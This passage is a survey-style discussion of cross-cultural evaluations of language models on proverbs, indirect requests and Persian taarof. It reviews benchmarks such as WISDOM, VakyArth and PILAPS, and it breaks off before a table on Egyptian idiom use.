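Averaged over all seven models, the ratings were 0.75 for English, 0.67 for Mandarin and 0.65 for Egyptian Arabic, but 0.34 for Moroccan Arabic, 0.22 for Mauritanian Arabic and 0.10 for Kashmiri. Three of the seven models are very small, so these averages understate what a good model can do. They also depend on only ten proverbs per variety, so the order of two neighbouring dialects may be due to chance, though the broad decline from standard languages to dialects is believable.

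Hindi scored 0.17, far below Luxembourgish at 0.43, even though Hindi has much more digital text. The models also chose the listed theme for only 6% of the Hindi proverbs, close to the 5% expected from random guessing. The Hindi items may contain a fault, although Chafik and colleagues don't report one.

A separate study of Yemeni proverbs, *Beyond Literal Meaning* (Thmer, Al-Laith and Shoaib, 2026), helps explain the low scores for dialects. It compared seven models' explanations with experts' explanations. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better than smaller models. The recurring errors were literal readings and explanations that didn't fit the culture. All seven models improved when the prompt contained a few examples. That few examples can't teach a model hundreds of other proverbs, so part of the improvement must come from showing it what kind of explanation the experts wanted. WISDOM's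 prompts had no examples, so its scores may be somewhat low for reasons unrelated to culture.

### Twenty overlapping themes

The best F1 score for sorting proverbs into themes was 0.35. F1 combines how often a model is right when it assigns a theme with how many of that theme's proverbs it finds. Gemini's accuracy was almost the same, at 35%.

That result is less poor than it sounds, because a proverb can fit several categories and WISDOM accepts only one as correct. The Egyptian proverb about selling water in the water-sellers' village could belong under "Wisdom, Knowledge & Experience", because it concerns experts, but it could also go under "Social Norms, Etiquette & Customs", "Communication & Speech" or "Humor, Irony, Paradox & Folly".

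People disagree about the themes too. When a second annotator sorted 100 proverbs in each of nine languages and dialects, their choices matched the first annotator's 56% of the time on average (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52). A model that matched the second annotator would therefore get a little over half the answers right.

The gap between models and people varies widely by language, which the overall score doesn't show. In Italian, the two annotators agreed on 50% of proverbs and the seven models averaged 45%, so the better models probably did as well as the second annotator. In Syrian Arabic, the annotators also agreed on 50%, but the models averaged only 16%. The vague categories can explain nearly all of the models' trouble with Italian, but not their much lower score in Syrian Arabic, where they must often have misunderstood the proverb.

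### Naming an equivalent

In the last task, GPT-5.4 did best, producing the expected proverb for about eight of nearly 600 pairs (1.4%). Gemini produced it for about seven. These figures are nearly useless as a measure of understanding, because a model's answer had to match the listed proverb almost word for word.

One of WISDOM's examples shows how strict exact matching is. The Mandarin proverb 无功不受禄 means that a person who has contributed nothing should not accept a reward. The listed French equivalent is *On n'a rien pour rien*, "you get nothing for nothing". Gemini answered *On n'a rien sans rien*, "you get nothing without something". Chafik and colleagues discuss this answer as a success, although it isn't an exact match. GPT-5.4 answered *Tout salaire mérite travail*, "all pay deserves work", which isn't a French proverb. It looks like a muddled version of the real proverb *Tout travail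 mérite salaire*, "all work deserves pay".

The listed answer is open to question as well. The Mandarin proverb expresses a scruple about accepting things one hasn't earned. The French one describes how the world works, and a person with no scruples could say it. The two probably ended up together because WISDOM links each proverb to an English one and then pairs proverbs that share an English link. Even if each link is reasonable, the paired proverbs can differ in meaning, and here the French one lacks the value that the Mandarin one expresses.

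Even carefully matched proverbs don't mean exactly the same thing. *Same Lesson, Different Story* pairs an Arabic proverb, "He who does not know a falcon will roast it", with "You never miss the water till the well runs dry". Both are about failing to appreciate something, but the man with the falcon never knew what he had, while the owner of the well took the water for granted. Falcons also have a prestige in Arab culture that well water doesn't have in England. When four open models wrote stories from such proverbs, the lesson mostly stayed the same across languages, but the characters' roles and their power over one another changed.

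MasalBench avoids some bad matches by leaving out Persian proverbs that have no clear English equivalent. Those proverbs are the most likely to express something distinctively Iranian, so leaving them out makes the test more reliable but less specific to Iran.

According to Liu and colleagues, the underlying meaning of proverbs usually expresses universal human experience. English speakers say that the apple doesn't fall far from the tree, Indonesians say much the same of bamboo shoots, and a Chinese proverb says that a rat's son knows how to dig a hole. If the lessons are nearly the same everywhere, a model can learn them without learning how one community's values differ from another's.

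### Risk in American, German and Chinese proverbs

The best-known evidence that proverbs do reflect such differences comes from research on financial risk. Earlier studies had found people in China more willing than Americans to take such risks. In *What Folklore Tells Us about Risk and Risk Taking*, Weber, Hsee and Sokolowska (1998) asked whether this was due to people's present economic situation or a longer-standing difference in culture. Because proverbs are old, a difference between the two countries' proverbs would point to culture.

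For one of the two studies in Ohio State University's *A Bird in The Hand?* (1998), the researchers chose 17 American and 17 Chinese proverbs related to risk, such as "A bird in the hand is worth two in the bush" and "Failure is the mother of success". In their own languages, 82 American and 87 Chinese students read all 34 proverbs without being told which country each came from. They rated each proverb's advice from 1 (avoid risk) to 5 (seek risk), once for financial decisions and once for social ones.

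Both groups rated the Chinese proverbs as more favourable to risk. A second study added German proverbs, which were rated between the American and Chinese ones but closer to the Chinese. Weber's explanation is that people in a collectivist society can take financial risks because family and friends will help them if they lose money, but they have to be more careful about offending those same people. Consistent with this, American students considered 63% of the American proverbs applicable to social decisions, compared with 73% of the Chinese ones.

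This is real evidence, because the students didn't know which country each proverb came from, and students from both countries agreed on the direction of the difference. But the difference was small. In one group of proverbs, the American students rated the American ones 2.83 on average and the Chinese ones 3.07, both very close to neutral. With only 17 proverbs from each country, choosing a few different proverbs could have changed the averages noticeably.

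Weber and colleagues also found that Chinese raters saw more encouragement to take financial risks than American raters did, wherever the proverb came from. Some of the difference was therefore in the readers, which makes it harder to infer a community's values from its proverbs. If Chinese and American annotators each supplied the correct answers for the same proverbs, the two datasets would contain different advice.

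It also isn't clear that the proverbs reflect a taste for risk. Weber and Hsee (1998), in *Cross-Cultural Differences in Risk Perception*, compared what people in China, the United States, Germany and Poland would pay for risky financial options. People in the four countries differed in how risky they thought the options were, but had similar attitudes to the risk they perceived. If a Chinese investor buys an option that an American refuses, he may think it is safer, perhaps because his family would cover a loss. A model that concluded from "Failure is the mother of success" that Chinese users value risk would make the same mistake as someone who thinks the woman on the bus values cheapness.

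### Fifty thousand pieces of advice

In *Proverbs As A Window On Collective Prescriptions*, Lejarraga, Wulff and Hertwig (2026) analysed 49,528 English-language proverbs from seven published collections. They used the model Gemma-3-27B to classify each proverb as giving guidance, like "Measure twice, cut once", or only describing the world, like "Every rose has its thorn". The model classified 67% as giving guidance. Two research assistants rated a sample of 500 and put the share at 74%.

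Gemma then placed each proverb on nine scales between opposites, such as caution and risk, or honesty and deception. An average near the middle of a scale can mean that few proverbs favour either side or that many favour opposite sides. To distinguish these cases, the researchers also calculated extremity, the share of guiding proverbs that favour a side, and polarity. Polarity runs from 0, when all of those proverbs favour the same side, to 1, when they are evenly split.

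The proverbs clearly favour caution, long-term thinking, honesty and kindness, and lean moderately towards suspicion over trust. They are most divided on autonomy versus compliance, with a polarity of about 0.65 in both Gemma's ratings and the assistants'. Averages are also close to the middle for cooperation versus competition, one's own interests versus other people's, and equality versus hierarchy.

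These results support the idea that proverbs carry values. If proverbs were only handy phrases for winning arguments, one would expect as many in favour of lying as against it. But a model that assumed every user prefers honesty to deception would usually be right, even without proverbs. It needs more help with questions such as whether a user would rather obey her parents or make her own choice, and English proverbs are most divided on those questions.

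Lejarraga and colleagues suggest that other cultures' proverbs may follow the same pattern, with firm advice where the right course depends little on circumstances and conflicting advice where it depends on them heavily. Their data can't show whether this is true, because five of the seven collections are American or British and the other two mix many cultures. A collection from one community can also include proverbs from another. One of the paper's English-language examples of suspicion, "Trust, but verify", is a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan made famous.

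They also counted every proverb once, however often people use it, and counted listed variants separately. A saying that nobody has used since 1850 therefore counts as much as "Look before you leap". If English speakers quote the cautious proverbs daily and the bold ones once a year, frequency of use might show a preference that can't be seen in a list. Measuring it would take an enormous amount of text, because people use proverbs more in speech than in writing.

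On the disputed scales, the assistants rated the proverbs as leaning towards hierarchy and self-interest, while Gemma rated them as leaning towards autonomy and as neutral or slightly favourable to other people's interests. Gemma may find more consideration in proverbs than people do because it was trained to be considerate. Its ratings are least dependable on these scales, which are the ones a developer would most want to use.

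### Old norms

People repeat proverbs for generations, and some outlast the opinions that produced them. This matters more for sayings about women, servants or neighbouring peoples than for advice about haste. When Azime, Tonja and colleagues (2024) built *ProverbEval*, a test in Amharic, Tigrinya, Ge'ez, Afaan Oromo and English, they removed every proverb they found that reinforced gender stereotypes or racial inequality.

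Leaving out contemptuous proverbs is understandable, since including them could reward a model for repeating contempt. But the omission is hard to reconcile with the same paper's description of proverbs as windows into a culture. If proverbs do show what a community values, a collection without the contemptuous ones makes the community look better than it is. Those proverbs may instead show only what some people in earlier generations valued, but then the same may be true of the pleasant ones.

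A collection's sources can also narrow the community it represents. WISDOM's 1,148 Syrian proverbs come from a printed collection of folk expressions from the Suwayda region in southern Syria, and its Mandarin proverbs come from a published collection on social, military and political themes. Learning all of them would teach a model something about Suwayda and Chinese statecraft, but perhaps less about Syrians from other regions or ordinary people in China.

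### The crab and the antelopes

Scholars have complained for four centuries that proverbs contradict one another. In English, "Look before you leap" conflicts with "He who hesitates is lost". The Akan of Ghana have two opposing proverbs about friendship. In one, the crab has no head because of friendship; in the other, antelopes walk in pairs so that one can blow a speck out of the other's eye.

Some scholars took such pairs as a sign of a divided society, in which classes hold different views or the community's ideals conflict with its members' selfish impulses. Yankah, in *Do Proverbs Contradict?* (1984), objects that a single person may use both proverbs. He argues that they only seem to contradict each other because scholars take them out of conversation and write them down as general truths. In conversation, a speaker already has an opinion about the matter at hand and uses a proverb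 to support it. A speaker uses the crab proverb for someone who trusts friends too readily, and the antelope proverb for someone whose refusal of all company has led to trouble.

Suppose Ama, who sells cloth in Kumasi, tells a chatbot that her friend Efua wants to rent a shop with her. She adds only the proverb "It is because of friendship that the crab has no head" and asks what the chatbot thinks.

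With knowledge of both proverbs, a model can infer that Ama has doubts about the shop, but not whether she values independence over friendship. She may distrust partnerships in general, or she may have had three good ones and know that Efua handles money badly. Next week she could quote the antelope proverb to a brother who insists on moving house alone.

A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that half of the people in Ama's position generally prefer to rely on themselves and half prefer to rely on friends. Faced with a partner like Efua, 30% of the self-reliant people would quote the crab, and so would 20% of the others. The probability that someone who quotes it is self-reliant is then

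(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6

So the proverb raises the probability only from 50% to 60%. If only 3% of the people who rely on friends would quote the crab, the probability would be 91%. These numbers are invented, but the strength of the evidence does depend on how often people with different values quote the proverb. To interpret it as a sign of Ama's values, a model has to know who quotes it and when, and no list of proverbs and their lessons contains that information.

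The meaning also depends on timing. Yankah points out that the crab proverb is a warning when used before anything has gone wrong and a comment on the disaster when used afterwards. If Efua has already disappeared with the deposit, the proverb is a comment on what she did, not advice about whether Ama should trust her.

The opinion may also not be Ama's. If she writes, "My mother keeps telling me about the crab," the doubts are her mother's, and Ama may be writing because she is tired of them. People also quote proverbs sarcastically or to reject them. Even when the speaker is sincere, some proverbs can support opposite judgements. Yankah cites one from the Jabo of Liberia, about villagers and strangers who walk around town at leisure, which people use both to praise and to condemn the same behaviour.

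Yankah found that the people he interviewed often struggled to say precisely what a proverb meant, and normally described the occasions on which they would use it instead. An earlier researcher pressed a Hausa man for the meaning of a single proverb and got a different answer on each of three successive days. BRoverbs leaves out three sayings because its creators couldn't agree on what they meant, including one about a little potato that sprawls across the ground when it is born. A dataset with one correct lesson per proverb has to leave out such cases or choose a lesson arbitrarily.

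On Yankah's account, proverbs still reveal something about the community. Speakers choose a proverb because their listeners accept it as true, and they hope it will lend their own opinion some authority. The crab and antelope proverbs therefore show which arguments an Akan audience will take seriously. Knowing this helps a model persuade someone or understand a family quarrel, but the model learns only which arguments the community accepts, and Ama can use any of them.

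None of the tests described here checks whether a model keeps these things apart. Researchers could test this by writing two versions of Ama's message, one with the crab and one in which she favours the shop and quotes the antelopes, and then asking the model about something unrelated, such as whether she would want to travel to a wedding alone. If its answer changed a great deal with the proverb, the model would be treating a remark about Efua as a description of Ama.

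## Indirect requests, refusals and ritual politeness

Most indirect speech lacks the fixed wording that lets a model learn the meanings of idioms and proverbs one at a time. People turn down invitations in many ways without saying no, often with sentences that someone else could say sincerely. "I'll see if I can get away" may be a refusal from one colleague and a promise to try from another, and the listener has to work out which. Tests of indirect speech therefore come closer than idiom tests to measuring whether a model can infer what a person intends.

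### Why people don't just say no

Listeners expect a speaker to cooperate, and Grice divided this cooperation into four maxims: say what is true, say as much as is needed, be relevant and be clear. In an example from Ma and colleagues, Ann asks Bill, "Do you sell paste?" and he answers, "I sell rubber cement." If Bill sold paste, "yes" would have been the more informative answer, so Ann concludes that he doesn't.

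Bill probably mentions the cement because it might work as a substitute. People who decline an invitation indirectly usually do so for a different reason, to spare someone's feelings. The four maxims don't cover this motive, but Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness does, since a refusal threatens the listener's face.

Their theory fits some cultures poorly because it treats indirectness largely as a way of not imposing on people. As Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) point out in *Read the Room, Read the Image*, other researchers have argued that politeness in Japanese and Korean depends more on respecting rank and age. A direct demand can then be polite if the speaker uses the right honorifics.

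Brown and Levinson allowed for some of this. In a passage that the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka quotes in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, they wrote that some cultures may let sincerity or efficiency override face. They added that such norms affect R, the term in their sum for how serious an imposition the act is. This lets the sum account for such cultures but makes it hard to refute, since a researcher can explain almost any difference between cultures by adjusting R afterwards. It is more useful to start by measuring how people in different places make requests.

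### How direct people are in different languages

Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper did this in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which they published as a book in 1989. The project gave speakers of several languages short written dialogues with a line missing and asked them to fill it in. The researchers then sorted the requests into three levels:

- Direct requests make the speaker's wish plain, as in "Leave me alone" or "I'd like to borrow your notes for a little while."
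- Conventionally indirect requests use a form that the community recognises as a way of asking, such as "Could you…?" or "How about cleaning up the kitchen?"
- Hints leave the listener to infer the request. Someone who wants a lift asks, "Will you be going home?" Someone who finds the kitchen filthy tells a flatmate, "You've been busy, haven't you?"

According to *request strategies across languages* (2013), a blog post that summarises this research, over half of requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish were conventionally indirect, and the share was much larger in Australian English. CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, which summarises a 1984 paper from the same project for language teachers, reports that 90% of requests in Australian English were indirect, including hints. That made Australians the least direct of the groups compared, which also included speakers of American English,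 Canadian French, Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish.

These figures are rough. The Argentinian sample was small, and the researchers wanted a larger one. People may also write a more careful request on a questionnaire than they would make to a flatmate.

CARLA warns that the Australians' indirectness doesn't make them more polite, and Blum-Kulka's work supports this. When she asked Israelis and Americans to rate how polite requests were, the Israelis rated hints as less polite than the Americans did. She connects this to the value Hebrew speakers place on *dugri* (straight) talk, which they associate with sincerity and solidarity. She also suggests that a hint can itself be an imposition, because the listener has to work out what it means.

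A model that recognises a hint still can't infer from the hint alone what the speaker cares about. For example, an American who wants her Israeli flatmate to clean the kitchen might say "You've been busy, haven't you?" She may be trying to be considerate, but he may wonder why she didn't just ask.

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall drew a much broader distinction between high-context cultures, where people leave much of the message to their relationship, shared background and silences, and low-context cultures, where they put most of it into words. Global IQ's *Edward T. Hall's Four Cultural Dimensions in Cross-Cultural Studies* traces the distinction to his book *Beyond Culture* (1976) and notes that he meant it as a continuum. Hall placed the Japanese, Arabs and southern Europeans towards the high end, and Germans, Scandinavians and Americans towards the low end.

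Hall's theory is popular, and some evidence fits it. Donghoon Kim, Yigang Pan and Heung Soo Park (1998) found that American, Chinese and Korean managers differed on 15 of 16 survey questions. But some of those questions covered matters other than communication, such as responsibility and commitment, and three countries can't establish a scale for the whole world. Peter Cardon's 2008 review of 224 articles from 1990 to 2006 concluded that the theory was underdeveloped and that the evidence did not substantiate it.

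Hall's scale also differs from the three levels of requests because it measures how much speakers leave to context. "Would you please clean up the mess you've made?" counts as indirect, but a listener can understand it without knowing the speaker. Australians can be very indirect in this sense while leaving little to context. The difference matters a great deal for a language model, because it can memorise "would you please" as easily as an idiom but can't memorise every remark that might be a hint.

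### "Let's see, I'll try"

A woman declining an invitation in Hindi may say *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try"). *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers recognise this as a polite refusal, but language models predict that she intends to come.

VakyArth, released in September 2026, has 578 items in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Four native speakers, one for each language, wrote the items. The items also cover implicature, social conventions, the order of ideas in a paragraph, and words such as "here" and "tomorrow", whose meaning depends on the situation. The researchers tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Llama-3-8B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3-32B, Sarvam-105B and Command-A-111B. They did not test any GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

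Many of the mistakes would be awkward in a real conversation. A Tamil host urges a departing guest to stay by asking, "What is the rush?", and models interpret this as a question about an emergency. An aunt greets a latecomer in Punjabi with "The VIP has arrived, now we can start the program", and all five models interpret this as a warm welcome.

However, four of the five models answered every multiple-choice question about Hindi speech acts correctly, and Qwen3-32B got 90%. The misreading of the soft refusal therefore probably came from another format, in which the model reads an utterance and a statement and decides whether the statement follows from the utterance, contradicts it or does neither. In that format, the models scored between 45% and 73% on Hindi speech acts.

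A list of options makes the task much easier, because someone who hasn't thought of the polite refusal may recognise it once "she is politely declining" appears among the answers. Nobody provides such a list in a conversation. Across all the languages and topics, Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall, got 86% of multiple-choice questions right but only 43% in the other format. After the usual correction for guessing, its scores were 0.81 and about 0.15.

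Some of the gap may come from debatable labels. "Let's see, I'll try" doesn't strictly contradict "She will come", since she might change her mind, so a careful reader could answer "neither". But this explains only a minority of the errors. When the correct label was "contradicts", models chose it 23% of the time, "neither" about as often, and "follows" 54% of the time. "Follows" is wrong even if she means what she says, because a promise to try doesn't imply that she will come.

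Singh and colleagues also found that where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading, models chose it in 59.1% of their wrong answers. Picking at random among the three wrong options would have given 33.3%.

This shows that the mistakes lean toward literal readings, not that models take most indirect speech literally. Gemma-4-31B was wrong on 14% of multiple-choice questions, so if the same share of its mistakes were literal readings, they would make up about 8% of its answers. Random choice is also a weak baseline, because the literal option may be the most tempting wrong answer. People who get such questions wrong might choose it just as often.

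In some mistakes, the models went beyond the literal meaning but got the speaker's intention wrong. When a Punjabi elder tells a younger relative "You look quite thin", she is showing that she cares, but all five models interpreted the remark as mockery. For a test meant to bear on values, that may be a worse mistake than taking the remark literally.

The scores for each language and topic are unreliable because most of them depend on about ten questions, so a single answer can move a score by ten percentage points. Writing the items in Latin letters, as many Indians do when typing, instead of in the languages' own scripts lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 76.5% to 70.6%. Sarvam-105B got 77% on multiple choice, nine points below the much smaller Gemma, even though its training gave special attention to Indian languages.

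Models also refuse indirectly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a test in which models responded to harmful requests in English and Farsi. In English, refusals began with phrases like "I cannot do". In Farsi, models often gave an explanation first or suggested a legal alternative, sometimes without ever stating that they refused. Another model, which judged the responses, missed the Farsi refusals unless they came at the beginning. It frequently missed explicit refusals too, so its errors had as much to do with the refusals' position as with their indirectness.

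### Taarof

At the end of a ride in Iran, a taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." A foreigner might thank him and get out, but an Iranian would normally insist on paying, because the offer is part of *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people offer, decline and insist without necessarily meaning it.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) contains 450 scenarios of this kind. Taarof is expected in about 70% of them and would be out of place in the rest. In one of the latter, an employee brings the whole office a traditional tea, and her boss would insult her by refusing it. The model being tested plays one of the people in the scenario and writes a reply, and GPT-4 judges whether the reply follows the custom. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 94% of 50 sampled replies.

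Three groups of 11 people answered 30 of the scenarios, so their results are only approximate. The table gives the percentage of suitable replies.

| Who replied | Taarof called for | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian. All date from 2024, so current models may do considerably better.

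The models' good results in the right-hand column don't show that they knew when to avoid taarof. A person who has never heard of it will correctly accept the tea, but will also make the mistake of accepting the free taxi ride. MIDI's literal uses expose the same kind of problem with idioms.

A passenger who concludes from the offer that the driver is exceptionally generous, or that he doesn't need the money, has also misjudged him. But the driver might be an old friend who means it. Even the native speakers gave a different reply from the expected one almost a fifth of the time, which suggests that some scenarios have more than one acceptable answer.

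Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 36.6% to 68.6% where custom called for taarof. GPT-4o gained 33 points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25, and the two small models 11 to 13. The larger models must therefore have learned much more about taarof than they applied in English, even though the English version specified that the scene was in Iran. Removing the mention of Iran barely changed their accuracy.

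This matters for Iranians who write to a chatbot in English. If one of them asks how to answer a colleague in Tehran who has offered to pay for lunch, the model may give advice that fits Canadian customs, even if it can describe Iranian customs correctly.

A reply can be polite and still violate taarof, the Persian custom of ritual politeness. An open-source classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were suitable where custom called for taarof. For example, when a driver declines payment out of taarof, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" is a polite reply but the wrong one, because the passenger is expected to insist on paying.

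Models sometimes gave the expected reply for a bad reason. When a woman in a restaurant offered to pay because her friend had paid last time, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that it was customary for the man to cover the meal, although the prompt had not specified that the model was playing a man. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku both scored about 13 points higher when the other person was a woman rather than a man. A score based only on what the model does would count the restaurant reply as cultural knowledge, even though the norm in that scenario does not depend on gender.

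Llama 3's accuracy on the scenarios that call for taarof rose from 37.2% to 57.6% with 12 examples in the prompt. Training it to prefer suitable replies over unsuitable ones raised its accuracy to 79.5%, close to the native speakers' score. But some of the improvement may be specific to this test, because GPT-4 both wrote many of the training examples and judged the results, and the training and test scenarios came from the same collection.

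### Sitcoms and short replies

The best source of evidence about newer models is *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026), a test in English and Mandarin from November 2026. Most of its 1,886 multiple-choice questions are about dialogue, chiefly brief exchanges, but 60 in each language are about longer dialogues from television comedies. Some other questions are about short scenarios that researchers wrote for the purpose. The table gives average accuracy in per cent for five of the eight models.

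| Model | Written, English | Written, Mandarin | Dialogue, English | Dialogue, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 97 | 95 | 86 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88 | 89 | 69 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 82 | 56 | 64 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 78 | 66 | 47 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58 | 47 | 44 | 33 |

Gemini's score in English fell by 11 points when the test changed from written scenarios to dialogue, while Llama-3.3-70B's fell by 32. Models that can reason before answering might have done better if Cao and colleagues had not turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum.

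These averages mix several skills, and only 20 of the written scenarios in each language test indirect requests. Gemini got 97% of those right in English and 100% in Mandarin, and the eight models averaged 87% and 81%. The longer dialogues test humour, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims.

The part of PILAPS closest to a soft refusal is a set of 718 short exchanges in each language. One person asks a question, another replies indirectly, and the model decides whether the reply means yes or no. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Gemini scored 86% in English and 89% in Mandarin, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 66% and 77%, and Llama-3.3-70B 65% and 69%. A model can evidently do well on carefully written indirect requests and still often fail to tell yes from no in a brief reply. However, the brief replies come with little context, and Cao and colleagues didn't measure how well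 people do on these exchanges.

Ten native speakers of each language at the University of Cambridge were also tested on the longer dialogues. Gemini beat their average on humour, irony and broken maxims in both languages, except on broken maxims in Mandarin, where it scored 90% and they scored 91%. Most of the other models scored well below the native speakers.

Gemini may have memorised some of the answers during training. The longer English dialogues come from *The Big Bang Theory* and the Mandarin ones from *My Own Swordsman*, both very popular series. Gemini's widest lead over people was on humour questions, where the correct answer is the original punchline. The researchers changed the characters' names and shortened the scenes, which makes them harder to recognise but doesn't rule out memorisation.

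PILAPS also compares models with people, which VakyArth does not. In the longer dialogues, literal readings made up a larger share of the models' mistakes than of people's, on every task and in both languages. The gap was modest in English, where 54% of the models' errors on irony were literal, compared with 45% of people's. For Mandarin irony, the figures were 76% and 15%, though people made so few mistakes that the 15% represents only about three answers.

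Weak models made most of the errors in these totals. But literal readings were also the most common error in nearly every combination of model, language and question type, so the pattern isn't due to one or two bad models.

Prompting a model to consider the speaker's state of mind before answering reduced the share of its errors that were literal readings, while a general instruction to reason step by step slightly increased that share. Cao and colleagues note that a model must also find the intended meaning after rejecting the literal one. With the state-of-mind prompt, many of the errors on written scenarios shifted to other wrong interpretations.

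### Hints in pictures

In conversation, much of the context is visible. "The air feels stuffy" is a stronger hint when the speaker is looking at a closed window. Kim, Chung and colleagues tested this with READI, a set of 102 items, 57 in Korean and 45 in English. Each item pairs an indirect request with a generated picture of the scene and four possible intentions. The requests follow the levels of Blum-Kulka's project, from "Can you open the window?" through strong hints ("I wish we had some fresh air") to mild ones ("The air feels stuffy").

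Gemini 3 did best, with 93% in English and 88% in Korean. GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%. The five open models, all with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, ranged from 29% to 76% in English and from 25% to 52% in Korean.

The models' average accuracy in English was 80% for conventional requests, 85% for strong hints and 45% for mild hints. In Korean it was 77%, 58% and 50%. GPT-5.2 understood every strong hint in English but only 8 of the 15 mild ones, while Gemini 3 understood 13 of the mild ones. With so few items, the exact figures matter less than where accuracy fell sharply, which was at mild hints in English and at strong hints in Korean. The researchers don't report how well people do, so some mild hints may be too vague for anyone to understand.

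When Kim and colleagues shuffled the pictures, so that each request came with a scene from another item, Gemini 3 still got 80% right in English and 81% in Korean. They take the drop in accuracy as evidence that the test requires models to combine words and images. The drop does show that the pictures help, but most of the answers evidently didn't depend on them. In one English item, for example, a student asks, "Do you think I could borrow your notes from yesterday's class?", and the correct option is that she wants to borrow the notes.

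The researchers' figures don't support their further claim that commercial models built for Korean hold up better as requests become more indirect. HyperCLOVA, the only such model in the test, got 81% of the strong hints in Korean right and 76% of the mild ones, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 together averaged 86% on strong hints and 75% on mild ones.

### Why models make opposite mistakes

Models tend to read familiar idioms figuratively even when the words are meant literally, but when they misread indirect speech, they tend to take it literally. Both mistakes may occur because the model chooses the words' usual meaning and gives too little weight to the situation. This is an inference from separate tests, none of which was designed to compare the two mistakes.

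A small formula shows how it could work. Suppose a listener is choosing between a non-literal meaning and a literal one:

odds of the non-literal meaning = U × E^w

U is the odds that the words usually carry the non-literal meaning, based on everything the listener has read. E is how much better the situation fits that meaning than the literal one. The exponent w is the weight the listener gives to the situation. It is 1 for an ideal listener and less than 1 for one who gives the situation too little attention.

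A listener hears that someone kicked the bucket and spilled the paint. If "kicked the bucket" is figurative 20 times as often as it is literal, and the spilled paint fits the literal meaning 100 times better, then the odds of the figurative meaning when w is 1 are 20 × 1/100, or 0.2, and the listener correctly chooses the literal meaning. When w is 0.5, the odds are 20 × 1/10, or 2, and the listener thinks that someone has died.

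Suppose a listener has heard "let's see, I'll try" used sincerely four times as often as to refuse, so U is 0.25, and a lukewarm answer to an invitation fits a refusal 9 times better than a sincere reply. When w is 1, the odds of a refusal are 2.25 and the listener hears a refusal, but when w is 0.5, the odds fall to 0.75 and the listener expects the speaker to come. The numbers are invented, but they show that the same inattention can make a listener too figurative about an idiom and too literal about a refusal.

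Several of the results fit this account. Models do well with "Can you…?", which is indirect but nearly always a request, so the usual meaning is the right one. They do worse with mild hints, which have no usual non-literal meaning. The account also predicts that models will read an idiom literally if they haven't learned it, as happened in VakyArth with a Punjabi speaker who says he will bathe in the Ganges once his daughter is married. He means that he looks forward to the relief of having fulfilled a parent's great duty, but all five models interpreted this as a plan to travel.

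The taarof results also fit if Persian wording is more strongly associated with the ritual than its English translation is. U would then change with the language even though the situation stays the same.

Another explanation for the literal readings, from Cao and colleagues, is that an unsure model may choose the literal option because it tends to resemble the original utterance. This is plausible, and it would mean that multiple-choice tests exaggerate the problem. But it can't be the whole explanation, because MIDI's literal options also resemble the phrase, and GPT-5.2 often rejected them even when they were correct. Resemblance probably matters most when the model has no strong memory of what the phrase means.

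There may also be no single cause, since the tests used different models and different kinds of questions. Or a model may not have learned that Hindi speakers use "let's see, I'll try" to decline. In that case U is wrong, and giving more weight to the situation would only partly help.

The causes call for different remedies. A developer could teach a model that *dekhte hain, try karungi* means no, which would improve its score on that item. But if the model still ignored the situation, it would interpret the phrase as a refusal every time, even from a woman who really was going to try. Researchers could test for this by writing two versions of the conversation, one in which she says the phrase and changes the subject, and another in which she says it and asks which train she should take.

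## Turning understanding into a fitting reply

A model may recognize that *dekhte hain, try karungi* ("let's see, I'll try") is a polite refusal in Hindi and still answer it badly, for example by asking the speaker why she doesn't want to come. Most tests of figurative and indirect speech check only whether the model understands the meaning. A few also require it to apply that understanding by using an idiom in a sentence, answering in the user's own units, writing to a boss or translating an advertisement. Models usually do worse on these tasks than on identifying the meaning.

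### Explaining an idiom and using it

Attia and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their Kinayat dataset contains 325 Egyptian idioms from a 1949 book. For each idiom, a model chooses between the correct explanation and a false one. GPT-4.1 wrote the false explanations by altering the correct ones, without seeing the idioms. The team also asked the same kind of question about 198 proverbs from 20 varieties of Arabic and 394 English proverbs.

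They tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. On average, the models chose correctly for 90.9% of the English proverbs, 86.6% of the Arabic proverbs and 76.3% of the Egyptian idioms. A random guess is right half the time, so after the usual correction for guessing the scores are 0.82, 0.73 and 0.53. Phrase length may explain some of the difference, because a shorter phrase gives a model fewer clues to its meaning. The English proverbs average six and a half words and the Egyptian idioms fewer than three.

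To test idiom use, the researchers picked 150 of the more familiar idioms. GPT-4.1 wrote a sentence in Egyptian Arabic for each, and a native speaker revised or replaced about half of them. The researchers blanked out the idiom in each sentence, and the model being tested had to choose between it and another idiom that the native speaker considered plausible but wrong. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the same 150 idioms.

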